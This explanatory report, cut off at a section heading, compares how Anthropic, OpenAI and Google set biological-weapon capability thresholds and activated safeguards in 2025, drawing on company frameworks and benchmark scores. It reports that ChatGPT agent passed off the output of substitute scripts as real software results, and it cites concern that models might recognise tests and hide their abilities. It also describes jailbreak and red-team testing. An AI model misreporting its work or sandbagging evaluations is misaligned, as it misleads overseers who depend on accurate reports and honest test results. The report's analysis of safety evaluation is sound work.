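# How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google came to activate stronger biological safeguards in 2025

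## The three companies' rules and what they decided between May and August 2025

Between 22 May and 7 August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released models with stronger protections against biological misuse than their earlier models had. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 first, followed by OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and, three weeks after ChatGPT agent, the reasoning model in OpenAI's GPT-5. All three companies had published rules requiring such protections for sufficiently dangerous models. None had established that its model was dangerous enough to require them under its own rules, but each activated the protections anyway and called it a precaution.

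The worry behind the rules is that biological knowledge is dual-use. A model that can explain a laboratory method to a student, or work out why an experiment failed, can do the same for someone who wants to make a weapon. OpenAI acknowledged in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that such a person would still need access to laboratories and sensitive materials, but said these barriers are not absolute. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, argued that materials are easier to obtain for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skills (quoted in Nolan, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, 2025).

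It is less clear how much that knowledge helps anyone. Specialists Anthropic consulted described the work as prone to failure, dependent on skill and full of bottlenecks. They expected a model to matter mainly through long, repeated assistance, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report on the Opus 4 decision. A single fact found in any reference work would matter little. The companies therefore try to estimate *uplift*, meaning how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it. They classify the danger as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), though biology took up most of the effort in 2025. OpenAI used its biological tests to indicate chemical risk as well, and Anthropic aimed its first new filters only at biological weapons.

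### How a capability threshold works

The companies wrote these rules themselves. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), METR, a non-profit AI safety organisation, introduced the general scheme in 2023, and Anthropic published its first version that September. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, issued its own in May 2024. By the summer of 2025 all three companies were using newly revised versions: Google's dates from 4 February, OpenAI's from 15 April and Anthropic's from 14 May, eight days before Opus 4 came out.

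All three companies' rules share the same basic design, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) summarizes at the start. A company defines in advance a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. It sets up tests to detect when a model reaches that level, and it prepares the safeguards before a model needs them.

The tests have to measure what a determined attacker could get from a model, and refusals would hide this. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore test a *helpful-only model*, a version with its refusals removed. Both also use *red-teaming*, in which testers try to get harmful help from a model or defeat its safeguards.

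Anthropic first does a quick check on whether a new model is "notably more capable" than the last fully tested one. A model meets that standard if effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in algorithms, has risen fourfold, or if six months of progress in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities have accumulated. It then gets a comprehensive assessment, which ends in a written Capability Report. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model takes a set of automated tests, each with a preset score indicating that the model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI can then order "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. Google runs early warning evaluations with an *alert threshold*. A model that reaches it may be approaching the dangerous level and needs further study.

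Models that cross Anthropic's threshold require the *ASL-3 Standard* (AI Safety Level 3), which adds protections against misuse and model theft to those of the ordinary ASL-2 level. OpenAI also requires both kinds of protection. The misuse protections include *real-time classifiers*, separate models that read prompts and answers and can block them. Anthropic built its classifiers mainly to stop *universal jailbreaks*, single prompting strategies that reliably defeat a system's safeguards across many harmful requests. Vetted users, such as biodefence researchers, may receive a less restricted model through *trusted access*.

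Each company still decides for itself how much risk is too much. METR (2025) compared company frameworks and noted that there is no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk.

### Three definitions of the dangerous level

Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons is called CBRN-3. OpenAI's is *High capability* in biology and chemistry. Google's is CBRN Uplift Level 1, one of several thresholds it calls *Critical Capability Levels* (CCLs). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) gives the definition in force that summer. The table quotes the three definitions part by part.

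| | CBRN-3 (Anthropic) | High capability (OpenAI) | CBRN Uplift Level 1 (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | "individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" | "novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "a low-resourced actor" |
| Help from the model | "significantly assist" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "significantly assist", by way of "dual-use scientific protocols" |
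| Harm | "obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons" | "create known biological or chemical threats" | "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" |
| Baseline | "2023-level online resources" | "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" | "not using generative AI systems" |

Anthropic and Google assume similar attackers but differ on their resources and expertise. Anthropic assumes attackers who have funding, up to a year, and no specialised expertise at the start. Google assumes someone with few resources and does not specify a level of education. A rich group of amateurs therefore fits Anthropic's description better, while a trained microbiologist on a small budget fits Google's better.

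Anthropic and OpenAI each describe the harm in more than one way. The summary in Anthropic's policy refers to helping people create or obtain *and* deploy a weapon, while the detailed appendix refers to obtaining, producing *or* deploying one. A model that gave serious help with only one stage would therefore meet the appendix's definition but not the summary's. OpenAI's framework refers to creating known biological or chemical threats, but the system cards of July and August (the safety reports that accompany its releases) describe the same threshold as helping a novice to create "severe biological harm". OpenAI defines severe harm elsewhere as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If the phrase has that meaning in the system cards, their threshold is higher than the framework's. Google's definition requires a mass casualty event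 but doesn't specify a number of casualties.

The rules also differ in scope. CBRN-3 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological dangers out of its main list in April, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

The baseline against which each company measures uplift matters most for interpreting its decisions. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, before the public had chatbots of this kind. Google compares a person using generative AI with a person not using it, and specifies no date. Anthropic chose to measure risk relative to the world of 2023, and admitted that this comparison is hard to make in practice. Its policy does not specify whether the chatbots of 2023 count among the "online resources". When it announced the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic used a different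 baseline, what is possible "without large language models", which is close to Google's.

None of these baselines rises when competitors release better models, so a new model could cross a threshold even if attackers could already get the same help from a rival's product. This follows from the rules' purpose of tracking how much danger AI has added in total, but it means that a crossing would be weak evidence of the extra danger from one more release.

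Each company's definition also depends on a word of degree ("significantly", "meaningful" or "substantial"). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI's wording does not settle whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The other two definitions have the same problem. Anthropic conceded that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a confidential list of the capabilities that would worry it, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the public could not check a model against that list. When the three companies reported over the summer that their models were near the threshold, each was therefore using a different and imprecise one.

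### The decisions in order

In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2, without the stronger safeguards, because it judged the model sufficiently far below the CBRN-3 threshold. The company noted some improvement on tasks that stand in for steps of weapons work, and it expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. After the launch, it decided to put enhanced protections on its next, most advanced model even if nobody had yet shown they were necessary. Anthropic said it wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to begin finding their faults.

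Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May under the ASL-3 Standard. It said that the model was clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet at some of the proxy tasks, and that some outside red-teamers had found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. On that basis, Anthropic "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". It did not claim that Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, but said it was still evaluating this and might go back to ASL-2 protections if it found that the model had not.

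Anthropic concluded, however, that Opus 4 did not need the safeguards for the next threshold up, CBRN-4, which concerns substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It had added that threshold to its policy only on 31 March, according to its log of policy changes. The timing is explained by the policy's requirement that Anthropic, when moving a model up to ASL-3, define any higher thresholds for which ASL-3 would be too weak and check that the model falls short of them.

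Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day as Opus 4, stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic said that it had improved on 3.7 Sonnet more modestly than Opus 4 had and did not approach the levels of concern. Because Anthropic applied ASL-3 to only one of its two new models, test results must have at least partly determined which model received the higher standard, even though the company had committed in advance to protecting its most capable model.

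OpenAI began on 18 June by announcing that it expected upcoming models to reach High capability in biology, though it made no claim about any particular new model. It placed o3, its leading reasoning model at the time, below that threshold. OpenAI acknowledged that such judgements rest on assumptions about the path to a weapon that are hard to test, and that they cannot definitively predict misuse in the real world.

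The first such model, ChatGPT agent, followed on 17 July. It can search many sources, operate a web browser and run code on a user's behalf. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had "decided to treat this launch as High capability", although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. The company applied the safeguards for High capability without concluding that the model had reached that level.

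OpenAI said its earlier models were "already on the cusp of High capability classification", and the new one was an incremental improvement on them. It argued that a series of such increases can carry a model over the threshold, even though any one of them might look minor. This is a fair answer to a real weakness of threshold systems: a developer that compares each model only with its predecessor could pass the threshold without ever seeing a step large enough to act on. Under this reasoning, the July decision depended little on any single result. However, the argument does not establish where the threshold is, and it would have supported the same decision one model earlier or later.

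Press coverage tended to blur the distinction. Nolan, writing in Fortune on 18 July, reported that OpenAI had classified the agent as having a "high" capability for biological risk, and added, "This means the model can provide meaningful assistance to 'novice' actors". That sentence presents the definition of the threshold as a finding about the model, and the headline did the same. Further down, the article reported that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence and quoted Barak's admission that the company could not say for sure. OpenAI's own staff contributed to the confusion, since Barak also wrote that "the risk is very real".

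Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August. It had run its full set of evaluations on the model because the model differed so much from the versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro it had tested before. Google DeepMind concluded that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios and stages to count as reaching the alert threshold for Uplift Level 1. It did not conclude whether the model had reached the CCL itself, and called for further study. The company added mitigations based on an internal *safety case*, a written argument, with evidence, that a system's remaining risk is acceptable. Google also cautioned that producing a CBRN threat in the real world is difficult and requires, among other things, restricted tools and materials.

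The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* confused Google's alert threshold with the CCL. It reported that Google's review found the model had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas", but Google reported no CCL as reached in any area. The article also said the model "may have reached" the alert threshold, when Google was definite that it had and undecided about the CCL. It then explained the alert threshold as significant help to low-resourced actors, which is essentially the definition of the CCL. The cybersecurity results in the same model card show why the distinction matters, because both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift while Google recorded that CCL as not reached.

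The last decision of the period came on 7 August with GPT-5, a system that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) extends the July decision to gpt-5-thinking in almost identical words, including the admission that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence.

### What the rules require when tests are inconclusive

All four releases are cases of *precautionary activation*, in which a company switches on the safeguards for a capability threshold without having established that the model crosses it. The reasoning starts from a limit of the tests, many of which are *rule-out tests* that a model must fail for the company to conclude that it lacks a dangerous ability. In a typical explanation, Google says its multiple-choice questions cover information that is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so a model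 that cannot answer them is less likely to be dangerous. A good score removes that reassurance but does not show that the model could guide anybody through the practical work. As models improve, companies therefore tend to lose their evidence of safety before they have evidence of danger.

Anthropic's policy has an explicit rule for this interval. Since October 2024, the company has had to make an affirmative case that a model is sufficiently far from each threshold. Before that, it relied on tests fixed in advance, which it came to think might miss new risks or be overly conservative. To make the case, Anthropic must map the plausible routes to harm, produce strong test evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, show that testers with an attacker's resources could not draw those skills out, and informally forecast how far results will improve before the next round of testing. If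 it cannot make the case, it must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, Anthropic anticipates a "substantial period" in which a model is not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk.

One line in Anthropic's May announcement is slightly misleading. The company wrote that its policy "allows us to err on the side of caution", which suggests that ASL-3 was optional for Opus 4. Anthropic did choose to build the protections early, but once it could not make the case for ASL-2, its policy required it to use them. Anthropic acknowledges this requirement earlier in the same announcement.

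OpenAI had no equivalent default. Its framework calls for a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" and lets reviewers find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or order deeper research. None of these options quite describes what the company did in July. The nearest support is a provision that work on safeguards should begin when a model "appears likely" to cross the threshold, even without a formal determination. OpenAI is also supposed to treat any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, which makes a good result less reassuring. Still, OpenAI used its discretion in the ChatGPT agent decision, whereas Anthropic followed a rule, and OpenAI could have decided differently. If the automated tests had stayed below their preset levels, the framework would have allowed the reviewers to recommend no further action.

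According to the summary in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, the framework requires Google to test how close a model is to a CCL and to apply mitigations. In response to the cyber alert, Google deployed mitigations and tested more often, while recording the cyber CCL as not reached. It went further with Deep Think, making a safety case while it was still unresolved whether the model had reached the relevant CCL.

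The case for acting early is that missing safeguards might contribute to mass deaths, while unnecessary ones block some legitimate questions and use some computing power but can be withdrawn later. OpenAI said it was unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection is enough. But acting early also lowers the pressure on a company to find out whether its model needs the safeguards, because once they are running it can sell the model either way. Anthropic's announcement set no date for settling that question.

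Each company makes these judgements internally. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member who oversees the policy, make the decision. Before a release goes ahead, they share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on changes to the policy. OpenAI's leadership appoints a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders, which reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Google DeepMind's internal Responsibility and Safety Council made the release decisions for Deep Think. Outside experts advise Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company's rules give them a veto.

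Both sets of rules also let the company relax its safeguards in response to a competitor. Anthropic reserves the right to lower its requirements if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without comparable safeguards, and so creates a serious risk. Anthropic reasons that its own share of the added risk would then be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in a similar case, but only if it rigorously confirms the rival's conduct, judges that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change, and remains more protective than the rival.

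## What written tests and computer-based tasks showed

Much of the published evidence behind the four releases comes from automated tests. Some are written examinations, and others are computer-based tasks that a model completes using search and biology software. For the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers' safety reports in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A company can repeat these question sets on every new model, and their numerical results are easier to compare over time and between companies than those of any other kind of evaluation.

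### How a rule-out test works

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes rule-out tests from *rule-in* tests, which can show that a model is above a capability threshold. A rule-in test must require consistent, reliable performance and usually involves a trial with human participants, which takes far more work.

To build a rule-out test, a company picks an ability that anyone seriously helping an attacker would need, such as working out why an experiment failed. It sets a passing score, often the average for human experts. It then gives the model every reasonable chance to pass by removing refusals, adding software tools, allowing several attempts and rewriting the prompts after failures. If the model still falls short, the company concludes that the model lacks an ability needed to seriously help an attacker.

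Passing a test only removes the reassurance that failing it would have given. A pass is more worrying if harmless models rarely pass, but in 2025 nobody could measure how often they did, because no company had a model it knew to be over the threshold.

A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to make it succeed. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that wrote several of the main tests, says in its essay *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that a motivated user with time and resources can probably get more out of a model than a standard test does, and that a model might recognise a test and hide what it can do.

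### The main tests

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of questions, often with images, about why laboratory work with viruses has gone wrong. SecureBio wanted the questions to be impossible to answer by searching the internet and to require *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

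That figure is for the harder form of the test, in which a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. On an older form, which asks for a single answer, the human average was 40%. Scores on the two forms are not comparable. Anthropic used the harder form. OpenAI used the single-answer form for ChatGPT agent in July, then switched to the harder form in the GPT-5 system card on SecureBio's recommendation (OpenAI, 2025). Google DeepMind used a single-answer form of an earlier version of the test.

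LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a broad multiple-choice test of laboratory biology. Anthropic ran the parts on reading figures, understanding protocols, handling DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning. In the protocol part, ProtocolQA, each question presents a published laboratory procedure with an error introduced, and the test-taker must identify how to fix it. OpenAI rewrote 108 of these questions to require short written answers, which makes guessing harder, and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs. The median scientist scored 42%, and the group's "consensus" score was 54%. Ho and Berg doubted that such artificial errors resemble real ones, and pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct procedure.

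Anthropic's long-form virology tasks, which SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop, come closer to real work. To succeed, a model with access to tools has to get every step right in a chain of steps involved in acquiring a virus, including design work and laboratory procedures. Anthropic also used 33 questions about biological weapons, written by Deloitte staff. Outside experts graded the models' answers by hand and compared them with answers collected in 2024 from novices, people with relevant degrees and specialists with PhDs.

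Highly experienced biologists wrote SecureBio's World-Class Biology question set to measure expertise that only a few scientists have. The questions are themselves harmless and serve as a proxy for riskier knowledge.

### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

The table sets the new Claude models' results beside Anthropic's marks and the results of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
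|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in | slightly below Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in | slightly below Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.720 |
| Weapons-knowledge questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| VCT | 22.1% | above the mark | above the mark, below 3.7 Sonnet | above the mark, slightly ahead of 3.7 Sonnet |
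| LAB-Bench | human level on all four parts | behind Sonnet 4 on three parts | near human level on three parts | human level or better on three parts |

Opus 4's 0.83 is the only one of these scores above a rule-in mark, and the strongest automated evidence of danger that any of the three companies published that summer. Anthropic still did not conclude that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. The 0.83 is the best of five attempts, which helps find a model's upper limit but doesn't show the consistency that Anthropic expects of a rule-in result. The improvement also came mainly from designing genetic sequences, which a model can do entirely on a computer, rather than from writing laboratory procedures.

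Other results suggested lower risk. Opus 4 fell ten questions short of the threshold on weapons knowledge and scored slightly below 3.7 Sonnet. It missed the LAB-Bench threshold because it scored well below human level at reading figures. In a SecureBio test of whether a model could get past gene-synthesis companies' order screening, no model completed the whole task in any trial. Under strict rule-out logic, any one of these failures should have ruled out the need for stronger safeguards on Opus 4.

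Anthropic did not apply the logic that strictly, and it had some reason not to. It considered the weapons-knowledge scores unreliable because people had graded them. It had also run LAB-Bench without search or biology software, so a low score there is weak evidence of what a fully equipped model could do. But this means Anthropic was weighing the tests against one another, so a reader cannot reconstruct the decision from the scores alone.

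Both of Sonnet 4's long-form scores were above 0.50, too high to rule the danger out. They fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's method calls for more evaluation. The company wrote that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-*in* mark. This was true but not sufficient, because its policy required an affirmative case that the model was sufficiently far from the threshold. Sonnet 4 scored below Opus 4 on the automated tests, but that difference did not justify different safeguards for the two. Anthropic also had results from expert red-teaming and a trial with participants, and in both Sonnet 4 was closer to 3.7 Sonnet than to Opus 4.

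Harder tests covered CBRN-4, the next threshold up. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on unusual problems in harmless biological engineering, compared with 0.41 for 3.7 Sonnet and 0.37 for Sonnet 4, with margins of error of 0.08 to 0.10. All three models scored clearly below the rule-out level on four of six computational biology tasks. These results supported Anthropic's finding that Opus 4 did not need the CBRN-4 safeguards.

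### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT agent performed much like earlier models. With refusals removed and browsing switched on, it did no better than they did on the virology questions. It had the highest score of the models on ProtocolQA but scored below both the median scientist's score and the consensus score. On multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, which OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, every model scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%. On OpenAI's long written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, the agent and o3 with browsing both scored above 20% on each stage.

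The clearest gain appeared in SecureBio's outside assessment. Its staff picked ten World-Class Biology questions that depend on a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If the agent were no better than o3 and the questions were all equally hard, it would still get at least four right about one time in twenty. The gain is therefore probably real, but the sample is tiny and SecureBio chose it to reveal the agent's strength at literature search. The ten questions were also unrepresentative, since o3 scored 44% on the full set.

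SecureBio's other samples were less striking. On 25 VCT questions, the agent answered the ones o3 could answer and failed the ones o3 couldn't. It did worse than o3 on two related tests, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, but the product had apparently changed during testing and begun to answer after one short step of reasoning. On computer-based tasks, the agent got a perfect score on a DNA design exercise in nearly every run and partly completed a task about acquiring a pathogen. When it failed to install a biological design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's results.

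SecureBio ran each full test ten times for GPT-5. The table gives the average scores of gpt-5-thinking, o3, Grok 4 (a model from Elon Musk's company xAI) and human experts who answered questions in their own fields. The models' standard deviations ranged from about one to four percentage points.

| Test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 41.4% | 42.0% | not given | 22.6% |
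| VCT, text-only questions | 46.0% | 44.8% | 45.8% | not given |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 51.4% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 51.7% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | 37.4% | not given |

On these figures, gpt-5-thinking was no more capable than o3, which OpenAI had placed below the High threshold. With refusals removed, the two models were also nearly level on a long virology design task, at 0.825 and 0.830. OpenAI's own tests gave similar results, with o3 still scoring best on tacit knowledge and ChatGPT agent on ProtocolQA. gpt-5-thinking came first, one percentage point ahead of o3, on TroubleshootingBench, a new set of questions about faults in unpublished laboratory procedures.

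OpenAI described gpt-5-thinking as still "on the cusp" of High capability and said it was applying the safeguards "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates". This is a reason to have protections running before a stronger model arrives, and it would apply even if GPT-5 had scored slightly worse than o3 on every test.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google ran Deep Think on the older virology test, three parts of LAB-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry that Ho and Berg likened to a science quiz. Google published the scores as a chart, in which Deep Think beat the best previous Gemini model on every benchmark.

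Gemini 2.5 Pro had also made statistically significant gains on the same benchmarks a few weeks earlier, according to *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's technical report on that family of models. Google reported no CBRN alert for it, so higher multiple-choice scores were evidently not enough to trigger one.

Google's open-ended questions also do not clearly distinguish the two models. Specialists judged the answers to questions about individual steps in various biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Deep Think's answers were often more detailed than those of earlier models, and sometimes more accurate. Some were precise and potentially usable, but the model did not consistently help with every key bottleneck. Google had described 2.5 Pro in almost the same words. Google DeepMind attributed the alert mainly to expert red-teaming, combined with Deep Think's general capabilities.

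The alert exposed a weakness in Google's forecasting method. Google sets its alert thresholds well below the CCLs, so that if a model stays under the alert threshold, no successor should reach the CCL before the next regular round of tests. After testing 2.5 Pro in versions up to 17 June, Google DeepMind judged that models developed before the next round were unlikely to reach the CBRN level. But on 1 August it could not say whether Deep Think had reached that level. The method depends on fairly continuous progress. Google guards against sudden jumps by testing again when a model looks exceptional, which is how it flagged Deep Think.

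### Earlier models had already passed the expert marks

The virology scores therefore make it hard to explain why all these decisions fell in the same eleven weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above the 22.1% expert average on the VCT, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2. GPT-4o, first released in May 2024, scored above the 40% human average on the older form of the test, and OpenAI did not apply its High safeguards to it. If beating experts at virology troubleshooting is a sign of danger, the companies acted late, OpenAI by more than a year; otherwise, the scores cannot explain why they acted in the summer of 2025.

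Rule-out logic offers a middle ground between these positions. A company can lose one reason for confidence and keep others, so a model passing the VCT need not change the decision while it still fails at another skill needed to help an attacker. On this view, the company should activate the safeguards when it loses its last good reason for confidence. This fits Anthropic fairly well. Its best model had passed the VCT mark before February, and between February and May its best model's score on one long-form task rose from the bottom of the middle zone to above the rule-in mark.

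It fits OpenAI and Google less well. OpenAI's models were below the ProtocolQA and tacit-knowledge consensus scores in both July and August, so no automated result shows when the company lost confidence. Google's multiple-choice scores rose with both of its models, but only Deep Think reached the alert threshold. No automated test used by all three companies moved from reassuring to worrying between May and August. Their models had been weakening the case for safety for a year or more, which makes precaution in 2025 understandable but doesn't explain why it came in those eleven weeks.

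### Can several small increases cross a threshold?

OpenAI justified its July decision by arguing that small increases add up. Suppose a test has a margin of error of four percentage points, and a company investigates only when a new model clearly beats the previous one. Five releases that each add three points would raise the score by fifteen points without prompting an investigation. If the threshold lay in that range, the company would have crossed it without noticing. Comparing each model with a fixed point instead of with its predecessor would solve this problem.

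Anthropic recognised the same danger in its tests for CBRN-4. On the unusual biological engineering problems, it counted a score level with 3.7 Sonnet's as only weak evidence that a new model was safe, because of what it called a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold. Earlier models had already beaten the roughly 10% that SecureBio's researchers expected of human experts, so the test had no fixed human benchmark left to use.

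OpenAI's argument depends partly on whether the small increases actually happened. ChatGPT agent improved on o3 at literature search and on ProtocolQA, but not on virology. gpt-5-thinking then scored about the same as o3. The summer's published scores therefore show one modest increase, tied to browsing, rather than a series. A longer series may well have led up to o3, but outsiders cannot total the increases from the system cards, because OpenAI changed the form of its virology test and revised o3's ProtocolQA score.

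The other claim is that o3 was already close to the threshold, but OpenAI did not say what scores would put a model "on the cusp". If o3 was that close, even a modest improvement would have created serious doubt, and July was a sensible time to act. If it was further away, one improvement in literature search would not have closed the gap. The decision on ChatGPT agent therefore rested on a judgement about how close o3 was, which the automated tests do not settle.

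### Saturation, web search and unpublished marks

*Saturation* can refer to two different problems. Anthropic called the VCT saturated because even 3.7 Sonnet had scored above the expert average, so the test could no longer be used to clear models. Ho and Berg meant that scores were approaching the maximum, where a test stops distinguishing one model from another. By that standard, they counted LAB-Bench and WMDP as largely saturated but not the VCT, on which the models SecureBio tested for OpenAI still got more than half the questions wrong. The VCT was therefore still a good measure of progress, even though it could no longer clear models.

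Web search also distorts scores through contamination, in which a model finds the answer to a test question online and may score well without having the ability the question is meant to measure. On ProtocolQA, OpenAI originally reported 43% for o3 with browsing, just above the median scientist's 42%, but o3 fell below the scientist's score after further efforts to remove contaminated results. For GPT-5, OpenAI blocked certain websites, used a classifier to look for cheating and had people review the cases it flagged. Anthropic found a similar problem in its computational biology tasks, where models sometimes reached very high scores by searching the literature or recalling it from training.

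Web search spoils a test when it finds the answer to the test question itself, because someone with a new problem in a real laboratory would have no published answer to find. Other searching can be fair, since an attacker would have a browser too, and a model that can assemble an answer from obscure papers gives real help. The ten World-Class Biology questions measured that ability. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes critics who object that biology exams measure facts anyone could have looked up, and it argues for tests closer to the expertise a weapon would require.

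Even well-designed tests are hard for outsiders to interpret. Anthropic kept some of its CBRN marks and results secret, though it shared the full assessment with its external testing partners. OpenAI published expert baselines but did not say which combination of scores would count as High capability. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared company reports with STREAM, a set of criteria for reporting such tests. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, at least in part, and 8 of 22 for the long written questions. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report at most 5 of 19. Some secrecy protects the public, since a detailed marking scheme for weapons questions could help an attacker. Ho and Berg did not think this explained all the secrecy, because companies also left out harmless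 details, such as how hard they had tried to draw out a model's abilities.

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on such tests. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) warned against relying on assessments that lack theoretical validity or rigour, or requiring them by law. Written questions do not test manual skill, and they barely address the difficulty of getting access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg accepted much of this criticism and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests no longer provided good evidence that models lacked this ability.

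SecureBio defended the tests as cheaper than laboratory trials. A test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and a fraction of that to run on another model. A laboratory trial large enough to give a clear answer costs millions, and researchers might manage one a year, while companies release models every few months. These are good reasons to use automated tests as a first check, but they don't make a high score easier to interpret.

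### Which tests remained in use in 2026

Anthropic was still using several of these tests in 2026. The contents list of its February 2026 system card includes the long-form virology tasks and the VCT, which Anthropic calls multimodal virology. An earlier Anthropic card had also kept LAB-Bench. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 57.4% on the VCT, compared with 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores on the long-form tasks ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 across the models compared, so even the lowest-scoring model was close to the old rule-in threshold.

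SecureBio kept using its own tests on OpenAI's models. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the model a score of about 54% on the VCT and also covers the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and World-Class Biology. Safeguards had made some scores harder to obtain. In another 2026 assessment, SecureBio reported that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on its human-pathogen and molecular biology tests, so it had to correct for refusals before comparing models. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes how SecureBio was moving from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

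By June 2026, Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern existing weapons. The VCT and the long-form virology tasks had become tests for CB-1, and the harder judgement was now whether the model had reached "CB-2", which concerns new weapons.

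## What biosecurity experts judged after working with the models

The automated tests gave each company mixed scores, so all three also asked specialists in biology and biosecurity to work with the models and judge how much they would help an attacker. This red-teaming tested the models' capabilities rather than their safeguards, which the companies mostly switched off first.

### What a specialist can find that a test cannot

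Anthropic asked biosecurity staff from the consultancy Deloitte to test its new Claude models for three days. They worked through scenarios of weapons development, looking for the steps where a project would usually stall and checking whether the model could get someone past them. Because they weren't limited to fixed questions and a marking scheme, they could follow up a vague answer, change approach when the model got stuck and use the result of one step in the next, as an attacker would.

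Two virologists from SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent was better than earlier models at handling "stacked" requests, which ask for background knowledge, experimental design and practical help in a single exchange. Tests that score problems one at a time would not detect this improvement.

Specialists can also judge how much an error matters, whereas on a multiple-choice test a mistake that would waste an afternoon loses the same mark as one that would ruin the project.

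### Useful help in some steps, serious errors in others

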